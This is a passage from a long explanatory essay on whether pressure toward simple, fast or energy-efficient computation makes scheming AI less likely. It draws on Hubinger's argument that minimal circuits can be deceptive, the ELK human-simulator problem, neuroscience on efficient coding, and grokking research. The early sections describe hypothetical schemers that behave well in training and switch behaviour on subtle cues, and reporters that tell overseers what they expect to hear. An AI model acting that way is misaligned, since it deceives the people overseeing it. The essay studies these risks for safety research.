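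Carlsmith defended a looser kind of counting. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, the numbers alone are a reason to take seriously the possibility that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even though he didn't choose at random. Knowing Bob's tastes could change the answer. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of that sort about neural networks, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little. This tendency would count against schemers, because a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith thought this evidence was worth arguing for directly.

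Another exchange was about a video-game agent that learned to run right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the training data. One commenter took this as evidence against predicting a model's goals by counting how many fit the data. Another replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and that a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't rule out any of its possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) restates the counting argument so that it applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The two sides still disagree about whether there is such a reason.

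### Christiano's question about small circuits

The simplicity argument puts no penalty on running time. Christiano suspected that selecting only for computational efficiency would remove the problem. In 2018 he posed the open question of whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an agent that, for example, makes good predictions only because it has realized that good predictors survive. His intuition was that if a circuit contains reasoning about whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could omit that reasoning and just predict well.

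This is hard to prove. The agent's reasoning may be so scrambled together with the useful computation that no efficient method could separate them. That rules out the obvious approach of giving a recipe for removing the agent, but a proof would only need to show that a smaller circuit exists.

The intuition also covers only agents that do well as a means to some other end. One commenter pointed out that human brains had too little computing power to work out from scratch which actions lead to the most descendants, so evolution gave people more immediate goals, such as eating tasty food and making friends. A minimal circuit built to match humans at having descendants might save gates in the same way. In a new environment, it would keep pursuing food and friends even when they no longer led to more descendants. Christiano agreed that this was important. He had thought such daemons were much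 more likely than the scheming kind, but also much easier to deal with.

### The reduction, step by step

Hubinger argued in a 2019 post that, under two assumptions, the smallest program can be deceptive. A program counts as deceptive here if its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, leads to deceptive behavior in at least one situation.

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these training examples". Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the set works by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it.
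2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Merge all the tasks into one. Each episode starts by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then follows that task's rules to the end, with no way to cross into another.
4. The expected score on the merged task equals the average score on the original set. A circuit therefore reaches the required score on one exactly when it reaches it on the other, and the smallest such circuit is the same for both.
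5. Whenever the merged task draws the bad case, this circuit finds a deceptive policy and runs it. The merged task is thus a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit.

John Wentworth pointed out in the comments that the merging argument never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so the proof would work for any property. It doesn't use the search either. It shows that if a minimal circuit has some property on one task in a set, then some single task has a minimal circuit with that property. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set of one. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, but said that the story about search makes the two assumptions believable.

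The second assumption is plausible because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. Suppose a search tries programs in order of length, reaching a 20-bit program after about a million tries and a 30-bit program after about a billion. Suppose also that each try takes only one step and that the longer program takes 5,000 fewer steps per run. The longer program then has to run about 215,000 times to make up for the extra search. If the task needs fewer runs than that, the fastest procedure overall stops at the short program, and the argument that short programs have bad goals applies to it. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* describes such a circuit as in a sense trying to do the right thing, since it does look for a policy that solves the task.

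### Storing the policy or searching for it

Rohin Shah doubted the first assumption. People train models to recognize images because nobody knows how to write the program directly. That limit doesn't apply to the smallest circuit, which is the smallest that exists whether or not anyone could find it. Shah therefore expected it to contain the finished policy rather than search for one. If the demand for speed removes unnecessary scheming, it should also remove unnecessary searching.

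Hubinger answered that stored policies take up more room as the number of tasks grows. If a learning procedure takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 1,000, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. With enough such functions, he expected repeatedly stepping downhill to beat looking up the answers. Shah accepted that a lookup table would lose on an unlimited set of inputs, but he still expected learning to lose to good rules of thumb that solve each problem directly.

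Part of this disagreement is about what "fastest" means. A large lookup table requires a large circuit, but an ordinary program can jump to the entry it needs and ignore the rest. If only the steps the program takes count, a lookup table will generally be faster than learning. Hubinger's argument therefore works best for a measure that penalizes length as well as time. Penalizing time alone would avoid the argument, but only by favoring lookup tables.

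### Passing the preference on

Hubinger calls the remaining problem "forwarding the guarantee". Designers can select a model for speed, but if that model runs its own search, it may select for something else. Designers would need a preference that produces a learner that applies the same preference in its own search.

Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked whether the preference for small circuits causes the deception or only fails to prevent deception that the inner search produces. In the second case, designers might be able to reward the inner search for applying the same size penalty.

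In some cases, a training loss could already do part of this by penalizing all of the model's computation, including running the policy it has found, since a slow policy raises the total. In the example above, the penalty affects the inner search once the policy runs more than about 215,000 times. It would put almost no pressure on a policy that runs only a few times after a long search.

James Lucassen tried to find a search that would pass on a preference for speed exactly, so that selecting the fastest search would also make that search find the fastest programs. He modeled the inner search as running many programs side by side, adding L new programs each round and advancing every program by K steps. A high ratio of K to L gives early programs plenty of time, while a low ratio tries more programs for less time each and so favors fast ones. The model's behavior was too erratic for him to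 find a ratio that met his goal. He also considered circuits in which no gate's output can be used twice, but these seemed too limited for interesting tasks. A third design gave each program an extra output that decides whether to answer directly or start another search, but it assumed that tasks split neatly into subtasks.

Any such method may be limited, because finding the smallest circuit for a problem is believed to be hard. Rahul Santhanam showed in 2020 that, under an unproven conjecture, the average difficulty of this task is tied to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that conjecture, a training method that could quickly find minimal circuits for all kinds of problems would break private-key cryptography. A practical method would probably find only circuits that are close to minimal, and a deceptive circuit might be one of them.

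### When imitating a human is cheaper

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, considers a penalty on computation for a different purpose. A powerful model predicts what cameras guarding a diamond will show, and may infer in the process whether a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the cameras. Designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the model has inferred. They want a direct translator, which reads the answer off the model's internal state, but they might get a human simulator, which predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer to every question where people can tell what the right answer is.

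Penalizing computation looks promising here because the predictive model has already computed where the diamond is. The translator can reuse that result, while the simulator also has to reconstruct a person's reasoning. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were fairly optimistic about this approach, and Hubinger was more skeptical.

The computation needed for translation can grow with the model, while the computation needed to simulate a person stays roughly the same. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion steps, and translation takes one step for every ten variables in the model. Translation then takes 100 million steps in a model with a billion variables, a tenth as many as simulation, but 10 billion steps in a model with 100 billion variables, ten times as many. Above 10 billion variables, a penalty on computation would favor the reporter that simulates a person, and so reports the diamond as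 safe whenever the cameras make it look safe.

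## The case from neuroscience that scarce energy makes codes orderly

Unlike most of the programs compared so far, brains are real, and they have always worked on a tight energy budget. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the calories a person takes in, according to *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*. For about seventy years, neuroscientists have asked how this budget affects the way neurons represent the world. One answer is that it makes the brain's codes orderly, and that similar constraints could make artificial networks easier to understand.

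### Few spikes to spend

In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that much of what reaches the eye is predictable. Someone who guesses the colors of a picture square by square will usually be right inside a patch of one color and make most mistakes at the edges. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons remove this redundancy from their signals, so that they fire few spikes (brief electrical pulses) for things the brain could have predicted. Neuroscientists call this idea efficient coding.

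Suppose ten neighboring receptors measure brightness levels of 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 90, 90, 90, 90 and 90. Neurons that fired in proportion to brightness would use 700 units of activity. If they sent the first level and after that only the changes, they would use 50 + 40 = 90 units. But for fine stripes that alternate between 0 and 90, firing in proportion to brightness would take 450 units and sending changes would take 810. As *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* points out, a code that is efficient for one kind of input is inefficient for others. An efficient code therefore has to fit what the animal usually sees.

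In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used rodent data to estimate how much energy signaling takes. Spikes accounted for 47% of it, and the currents they trigger in receiving cells for another 34%. Attwell and Laughlin predicted that the brain would use a distributed code, in which a pattern across many neurons represents each item, with at most 15% of neurons active at once. A group of 100 neurons can represent 100 different items if exactly one fires at a time, but about 2.5 × 10^17 if exactly 15 fire together, which takes only 15 times as many spikes.

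The 47% estimate was too high because it relied on measurements from squid, whose spikes waste much more energy than those of mammals. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) estimates the share for spikes in the cerebral cortex at 21% and the share for receiving currents at 50%. Sending fewer spikes still saves energy on both, but the strength of the connections matters more than the earlier estimate suggested. Anyone who adds an energy penalty to a model has to decide how to weigh the number of spikes against connection strength, and that choice can affect the results.

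Efficient coding had one of its best-known successes in 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to account for neurons in the visual cortex. They looked for a set of small image patterns from which a computer could rebuild patches of natural photographs. Each patch was a weighted sum of the patterns, and they minimized

reconstruction error + λ × cost of the weights

where the cost favored using only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns that emerged were mostly short edges, each at a particular place and angle. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges of just this kind. The model contained no information about neurons or edges, only photographs and a preference for low activity.

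### One variable per neuron

Edge detectors are easy to interpret because each one responds to something a person can name. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions, saving energy forces neurons to be interpretable in a similar way.

Their theorem concerns neurons that represent several independent variables, such as an animal's position and the direction of a nearby object. All the variables have an average of zero, the same variance, and a range from −a to a. Each neuron's firing is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant baseline, and it can't be negative. The total variance of the firing is fixed, so the network can't save energy by falling silent. Under these conditions, each neuron depends on at most one variable in every code that minimizes mean squared firing.

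The proof comes down to the baseline. A neuron's mean squared firing is its variance plus the square of its average, and the average is the baseline. The baseline has to be high enough to keep the neuron at or above zero even at its lowest point. If a neuron gives two variables the weights m₁ and m₂, both can be at their worst values at once, so the baseline has to be a(|m₁| + |m₂|). Its square is

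a² × (m₁² + m₂² + 2|m₁||m₂|)

The last term is the extra cost of mixing, and it disappears only if one of the weights is zero.

Suppose x and y are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that each has a variance of 1/3. With one neuron for each variable, the firing rates are x + 1 and y + 1, and the total cost is

2 × (1/3 + 1) ≈ 2.67

The two neurons could instead carry the scaled sum (x + y)/√2 and the scaled difference (x − y)/√2. This code holds the same information and has the same variance, but each neuron can now fall as low as −√2, so it needs a baseline of √2. The cost rises to

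2 × (1/3 + 2) ≈ 4.67

If firing could be negative, neither code would need a baseline and both would use the same energy, 2/3. An energy penalty alone therefore doesn't favor separating the variables.

Whittington and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of six independent variables. With non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights, the networks developed a separate group of neurons for each variable. When any one of these constraints was removed, individual neurons again responded to several variables. A penalty that encouraged only a few neurons to be active did not separate the variables. In deeper networks with more complicated inputs, only the later layers separated them.

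The theorem has since needed a correction because one published version omitted the condition that firing must be a linear function of the variables, and without that condition the result is false. The counterexample encodes the same x and y with four neurons. Two carry the scaled sum, one firing when it is positive and the other when it is negative, and the other two do the same for the difference. None needs a baseline, so the code's energy use is only 2/3, half the 4/3 of the best linear code with equally strong output connections. Splitting x and y into positive and negative parts would also use 2/3, so in this example neither code uses less energy than the other. For nonlinear networks, which include nearly all modern AI models, the evidence for separation comes from experiments.

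### When the data have no corners

The result also depends on the data. In the first example, x and y could both be −1 at the same time, and this is why the mixed neurons needed such a high baseline. Now suppose that x and y are spread evenly over the diamond where |x| + |y| is at most 1. They are still uncorrelated, but when one is at its extreme the other has to be zero. Each has a variance of 1/6. Separate neurons still need a baseline of 1, so they cost

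2 × (1/6 + 1) ≈ 2.33

The scaled sum and difference never fall below −1/√2, so the mixed neurons cost only

2 × (1/6 + 1/2) ≈ 1.33

and mixing is now cheaper.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when this happens in linear networks. For two uncorrelated variables with an average of zero and symmetric ranges, separate neurons are best if every pair of non-zero weights satisfies

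(lowest value of w₁x + w₂y)² > (w₁ × lowest x)² + (w₂ × lowest y)²

With both weights equal to 1, the inequality holds for the square (4 > 2) but fails for the diamond (1 > 2). In general, neurons separate if the data reach far enough into the corners. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting a single corner point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

They found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. One network was trained on images with a single bright pixel to output which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. When all combinations of the two answers were equally common, different neurons encoded each answer. Removing the combinations at the corners made individual neurons encode both. Removing the diagonal, or correlating the answers while keeping the corners, had much less effect.

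This may explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. In one rodent experiment, the grid pattern warped toward rewards, so the cells carried information about both place and reward, but in another it stayed purely spatial. The first experiment kept the possible reward locations fixed for the day, so some combinations of place and reward never occurred. The second included periods of random rewards, which made every combination possible. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on both arrangements and on mixtures of them. The networks' neurons combined place and reward only when every room had fixed rewards.

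A few rare points can matter so much because the theory assumes that the network has to reproduce every data point perfectly, however rare. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored points with very low probability.

The diamond also shows that whether a neuron counts as "mixed" depends on which variables are used to describe the data. Over the diamond, x and y depend on each other, but their sum and difference are independent. The code that uses less energy therefore gives each neuron one independent variable, though a researcher who thought in terms of x and y would call both neurons mixed. Efficiency can make a code follow the structure of the data without making it follow the concepts that people would use.

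### Predicting the input to save energy

Efficient coding also suggests that neurons should predict their next input and cancel out what they predicted. Some neuroscientists think the brain has dedicated circuits for this, an idea called predictive coding. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tested whether such circuits could develop solely from pressure to use less energy.

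One study trained a network of 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image, on handwritten digits shown in counting order. At each step, a unit received the brightness of its pixel plus signals from the other units. The network had no task, and training only minimized the average size of this total input, which served as the measure of energy use. The network couldn't change the brightness of the pixels, so it could save energy only by having the units cancel each other's input.

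The trained networks learned to suppress the digit that was coming next, and did so more precisely as the sequence went on. On average, about 17 units seemed to carry predictions, and about 552 responded to surprises. With the prediction units disabled, the networks still made a crude first prediction but no longer improved on it. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. The experiment gave similar results on color photographs, although those networks had only about two prediction units out of 3,072.

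The result depended on how energy was measured. Networks trained only to reduce their output did so, but they relied on strong inhibitory connections that used more energy overall, and their predictions were blurry. The successful measure also comes close to rewarding prediction directly. If the total input is the pixel plus the signal from other units, it is smallest when that signal is exactly the negative of the pixel. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that nothing in the measure requires separate prediction and error units. The emergence of those separate units is therefore stronger evidence for their view than the prediction itself.

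Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, applied the same cost to a network that received small patches of a scene along with signals about upcoming eye movements. The network learned to predict what the eye would see next. To do this, it converted eye positions into positions within the image, an intermediate step that the energy cost produced without the network being explicitly trained to perform it.

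### The price of connections

Long connections take up space and need energy to build and maintain. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues fixed a network's units in three-dimensional space and trained it on a simple reasoning task. They penalized strong connections between distant units, adjusting the penalty for each connection's role in communication across the network. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Achterberg said the brain's need to save resources helps explain why brains look the way they do.

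The networks developed several features of the primate cortex. The wiring penalty made their layout orderly. Units with similar functions ended up near each other, and the networks formed modules, which are groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. But individual units responded to mixtures of task variables, which made them hard to label. With non-negative firing, by contrast, each neuron carried one variable.

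Later work suggests that the effect of a wiring cost depends on the network and its task. Aslan and Nitschke (2025), in *Paying the Price for Reach*, varied the size of the penalty in networks of 50, 100 and 200 units and found that efficient wiring depended on network size. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that network activity came to resemble human brain activity only when spatial layout was combined with task inputs. The layout shaped the connections first, and learning the task then partly undid the layout's influence.

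An older paper, *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), used simulated evolution, which keeps the best networks in each generation and randomly changes copies of them. One task was to recognize patterns on the left and right halves of a tiny artificial retina and combine the two answers. Some populations were selected for performance alone, and others for both performance and having few connections. Networks in the second group became much more modular and adapted faster when the task changed.

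The retina task divides naturally into a left and a right half, so a modular network can solve it with few connections. Evolution for performance alone usually didn't find that solution. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found the same for tasks built up in stages. Networks evolved with a connection cost became both modular and hierarchical and performed better, while those evolved without one didn't become hierarchical even when the task was. The connection cost seems to have helped evolution find structure that was already in the task, rather than create order where the task had none.

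### What hungry mice do

All of these models penalized energy use while the network was learning or evolving. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, studied the effect of scarce energy on a brain that has already developed. They restricted the food of mice and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex.

The neurons used 29% less energy at their synapses, the junctions where they receive signals from other cells, by weakening the incoming currents. They also became easier to excite, so they fired about as often as before. But their responses varied more from one occasion to the next. Their tuning to the angle of a line also became 32% broader, so a neuron that used to respond to lines within 25 degrees of its preferred angle would now respond within about 33. The mice also became worse at telling similar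 images apart.

Scarcity made this code less precise, with no sign that it became more orderly. The theorem and the simulations describe the best code for a given energy budget, which learning or evolution may take a long time to reach. A sudden shortage may just degrade the existing code. The effect may also not hold for all mice, since the animals in this experiment were male, and *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* reports that females are more resilient.

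### Orderly codes, readable codes and goals

Knowing that a network uses as little energy as possible may still leave much of its circuit unknown. In *Response time of lateral predictive coding and benefits of modular structures*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched 600 times for the lowest-energy connections in a simple ten-unit network that picks out a hidden signal. In 138 of the searches, they reached the same minimum energy but with different connections. One of these circuits took about 100 units of time to settle after a change in its input, while another took about 1.1.

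A separated code can also look mixed to an observer who doesn't know all the variables. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed only one object. When they analyzed the network as if they knew of only two objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two. Researchers rarely know all the variables in a large AI model. The theorem also assumes at least as many neurons as variables, and networks with fewer may use superposition, storing several features in overlapping sets of neurons.

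In these studies, researchers chose the penalties and built them into the training. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) points out that ordinary computer chips impose no comparable penalty, because they carry out every multiplication whether or not the connection is useful.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few biological constraints, such as non-negative firing and limited energy, largely determine which algorithm a brain learns, though they admit this is far from established. Their clearest example is a toy task in which a network sorts four data points into two classes. The network can combine the first two coordinates, or it can read the answer directly from the third, where a gap separates the classes.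 Networks use the third coordinate when the gap is large and the other two when it is small. An earlier explanation was that networks learn one method faster than the other, but Whittington and Dorrell show that a difference in energy use gives the same result. A small gap takes more energy to read because it needs larger weights. To turn a gap of 0.1 into an output difference of 1, for example, the weights have to amplify it tenfold.

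This is direct evidence that penalizing energy use can change a network's method, although only in a very small network. Both methods classify all four points correctly, but they could disagree on a new point whose third coordinate belonged to the other class. Similarly, the maze agent could learn to look for doors or for red things. But the toy network only sorts points and has no goal, and none of the other experiments measured goals. An agent that learned to seek red things could have just as orderly a code as one that learned to seek doors.

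## Whether ordinary training applies enough pressure to matter

In those experiments, researchers added an energy penalty to the training. Developers of language models rarely do this, and sceptics argue that without one, training puts little pressure on models to learn economical programs.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that training holds time and memory constant and selects instead for a low parameter norm. Human programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent works on a computation of fixed size, so the network gains nothing by finishing early. Vendrov's example allows at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

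Belrose raised a similar objection in her debate with Hubinger about counting arguments. She wrote that deep learning never compares programs of different lengths or speeds, because it only adjusts the weights of one circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. She concluded that speed priors and circuit priors are irrelevant. Hubinger replied that the theory was easy to restrict to programs of a fixed size, but Belrose couldn't see how.

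Carlsmith distinguishes two ways in which saving resources could affect what a model learns. A model might use the resources it saves to earn more reward, or training might favor models that use fewer resources even when they earn no more reward. We know that training selects for reward, but we know much less about what else it selects for. He compares this to guessing which house someone bought when we know that they searched hard for the lowest price and also had some tastes we don't understand. He would base his guess on price. On this view, data and reward determine most of what a model learns, and Carlsmith accepts that the tiny differences in resource use between schemers and honest models could be lost in the noise of training.

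### Simple functions are more common

One possible answer to Belrose's objection is that, although networks of the same design can't differ in length, more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. If so, even a random choice of weights would favor simple functions. By 2018, researchers had tested this by giving untrained networks random weights and recording which function each one computed, and they had found a strong preference for simple functions. But nobody could change the preference much, so some other property of networks might still have explained why they generalize.

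Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, got around this by using networks in which the spread of the random weights controls the strength of the preference. They started with functions that turn seven bits into one. Each function gives an answer for each of 128 inputs, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The researchers drew 100 million random sets of weights for networks with ten layers of 40 units. They based their measure of a function's complexity, K, on how far a standard compression method could shorten its string.

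With a narrow spread of weights, the probability of getting a particular function was roughly proportional to

2^(−K)

This exponential fall in probability offsets the growth in the number of functions, since the number with complexity K grows like 2^K. There are about a trillion times as many functions at 60 bits as at 20, but each is about a trillion times less likely, so the two groups come up about equally often. If the preference for simplicity were slightly weaker, with probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), the 60-bit group would come up 16 times as often as the 20-bit group, and a 120-bit group about 1,000 times as often. With the widest spread of weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but most of the functions that came up were complicated because there are so many of them.

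The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random would do no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, networks with the stronger preference made clearly fewer mistakes. They usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the others learned a more complicated one. When the target was very complicated, both did badly.

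Some pressure toward simplicity therefore exists before training starts, even without weight decay or any other penalty. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as random sampling of weights does, counting only the samples that fit the training data. This supports Hubinger's way of counting over Belrose's, at least in small networks.

It is less clear which kind of simplicity larger networks prefer. On pictures of handwritten digits, widening the spread of the starting weights again made networks generalize worse. But the researchers measured complexity by the density of the boundaries where a network changes its answer, which is closer to smoothness than to description length. A commenter on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) pointed out that a function can have a short description without being smooth, or be smooth without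 having a short description. A tall square wave jumps abruptly but has a short description, while a random walk is smooth but takes many bits to write down. The commenter argued that weight decay makes a function smoother without shortening its description, and that storing weights at lower precision shortens the description without making the function smoother. Musat's theorem does tie a low norm to a short description, but only for the best possible looped network.

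K also doesn't depend on how a network computes its answers. A network that plans and one that follows rules of thumb have the same K if their answers match on every input, so these experiments can't show which kind of network training is more likely to produce.

### Two circuits in one network

Weight decay adds a second pressure, and experiments on grokking show that it can change how a network solves a task. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples but does badly on new ones. Much later in training, it starts getting the new ones right. This is puzzling because its score on the training examples was already nearly perfect.

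*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes two competing circuits in a network, one that memorizes the answers and one that computes them by a general method. The network produces a number called a logit for each possible answer. A larger logit for the right answer means more confidence and a lower loss, even when the network already gets every answer right. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. Training can reduce the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

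Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because the memorizing circuit has to store every new example, while the general one already handles it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reaching a certain logit incurs a weight decay penalty of one unit per example for the memorizing circuit and 900 units in total for the general one. The memorizing circuit then has the smaller penalty with 500 examples, but more than twice the general circuit's penalty with 2,000. The penalties are equal at 900 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size doesn't change.

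The delay occurs because the general circuit takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation in which they could control both circuits. The system never learned to handle new examples when the general circuit was less efficient, and it handled them without a delay when it learned both circuits equally quickly.

They then trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained some on random answers. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same logit, while networks that used the general method did not.

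The theory also predicted that a network that had grokked would go back from the general method to memorizing if its training continued with fewer examples than the critical number. Experiments confirmed this. Accuracy on new examples dropped from nearly perfect to near zero as the reduced dataset got smaller, and the drop came at the same size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, the circuits could also end up evenly matched. Of 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, including one that leveled off at 83%.

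These reversals are evidence that efficiency pressures still affect a model after it gets the answers right. A small pressure can outweigh noise over many updates because it always pushes in the same direction. For example, if weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per update, a weight that no longer helps with the task falls to 37% of its size after 1,000 updates and to less than 0.01% after 10,000.

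But modular addition is an unusually simple case, with one inefficient method, one efficient method and nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that each contribute something, such as circuits for spelling, grammar or arithmetic. No single circuit gets every training example right, so even their definition of efficiency becomes less clear.

### What newer experiments have changed

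Networks can also grok without weight decay, though it usually takes longer. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suspect that gradient descent favors efficient circuits even without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) adds cases in which the parameter norm keeps growing while the network learns to generalize, so grokking doesn't require the norm to shrink. The explanation based on competing circuits could still hold, because efficiency is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given norm, and a network can shift toward the more efficient circuit while its total norm rises.

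With weight decay, the weight norm predicts the moment of grokking quite well. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that the norm first overshoots and then falls, and that the network groks as the norm approaches a particular value. With strong weight decay, this value stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grokking varied sevenfold. The value rose to about 63 with a tenth of the weight decay, and was also higher for larger arithmetic problems.

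The amount of data seems to matter more than the strength of the penalty, which fits the sceptics' view better. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the time before a network generalizes is roughly proportional to

D^(−2.04) × λ^(−0.64)

where D is the fraction of the possible data used for training and λ is the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling weight decay cuts it only to about 64%. It would take about nine times as much weight decay to match the effect of twice the data. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) likewise relates the critical dataset size to how much of the problem the examples cover. Its networks, with only 12,000 parameters, learned addition modulo 10 in all ten runs at one setting of weight decay, and memorized only slightly before they generalized.

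*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) concludes that weight decay drives compression, not generalization. The experiment took a network that had already grokked a task about nested brackets and continued training it under four weight decay settings. The network kept its general method even without weight decay. With weight decay, it re-encoded its information about nesting depth in a form that a simple linear formula captured less well. But since the experiment began after grokking, it shows only that the network didn't need weight decay to keep the general method. Weight decay might still have helped the network find that method.

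Networks don't always keep the general method, either. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes networks that grok and later lose their ability to handle new examples, in a way that depends on weight decay. Researchers still can't reliably predict how large a network must be to grok. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests a prediction based on how long networks take to memorize and to generalize. When weight decay varied, that prediction did no better than one based only on the arithmetic problem and the amount of weight decay.

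### Steps to spare

Grokking gives no evidence of pressure for speed, since the network runs the same layers whether it memorizes or uses the general method.

Vendrov's argument does leave room for one kind of time pressure, since a network that uses steps for a search can't use them for something better. This matters only if steps are scarce. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines whether they are, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models under-use their depth across model sizes, training methods and task difficulties. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including some trained to write out their reasoning. One measure was how much the direction of the internal signal changes from layer to layer. Another was what the model would predict if the signal at each layer were final. The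 paper acknowledges that researchers still need better-tested measures of depth use. A layer that changes the signal only a little could still do something important.

Spare layers would leave room for the ten extra steps in Carlsmith's example, but they wouldn't make long computations easy to learn. In a standard network, each round of a loop needs its own weights in its own layers. Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* argued that gradient descent therefore has to learn every round separately, because it adjusts each weight without regard to how the others are changing. Long chains of steps may be hard to learn even though running them takes no extra compute. This difficulty would favor short computations to some extent, but it wouldn't penalize a model for using a long chain it had already learned.

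### The trouble with the smallest network

Developers could apply pressure for speed by choosing the smallest network that fits the training data, since smaller networks do less computation. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that this would probably produce a bad model, because performance on new data dips at around that size and recovers only in larger networks, a pattern called double descent. In one set of experiments, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

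Suppose someone fits a curve to ten noisy measurements using a formula with ten adjustable numbers. Usually only one such curve passes through all ten points, and it has to bend wildly to follow the noise. With 1,000 adjustable numbers, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and some are much smoother, so a preference for simplicity can affect which curve is chosen.

Hubinger draws the same lesson about networks in *Inductive biases stick around*. Once a network fits all its training data, a larger one can't fit that data any better, so if it does better on new data, the improvement must come from the learning method's bias toward certain solutions. He concludes that larger models can in effect be simpler than smaller ones, and that simplicity will keep mattering as models grow. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger suggest that grokking is the same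 process, with longer training in place of a larger network.

One commenter replied that double descent appears only when people train models for far longer than necessary. The commenter said that if developers stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, performance keeps improving as models get larger. Hubinger's opponents could accept that double descent is real and still doubt that it happens in most realistic training.

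Even where double descent happens, it is not an argument against a penalty on depth alone, as Hubinger accepts. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* noted that the experiments usually vary a network's width. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so developers could make a network much shallower and keep its performance by making it wider.

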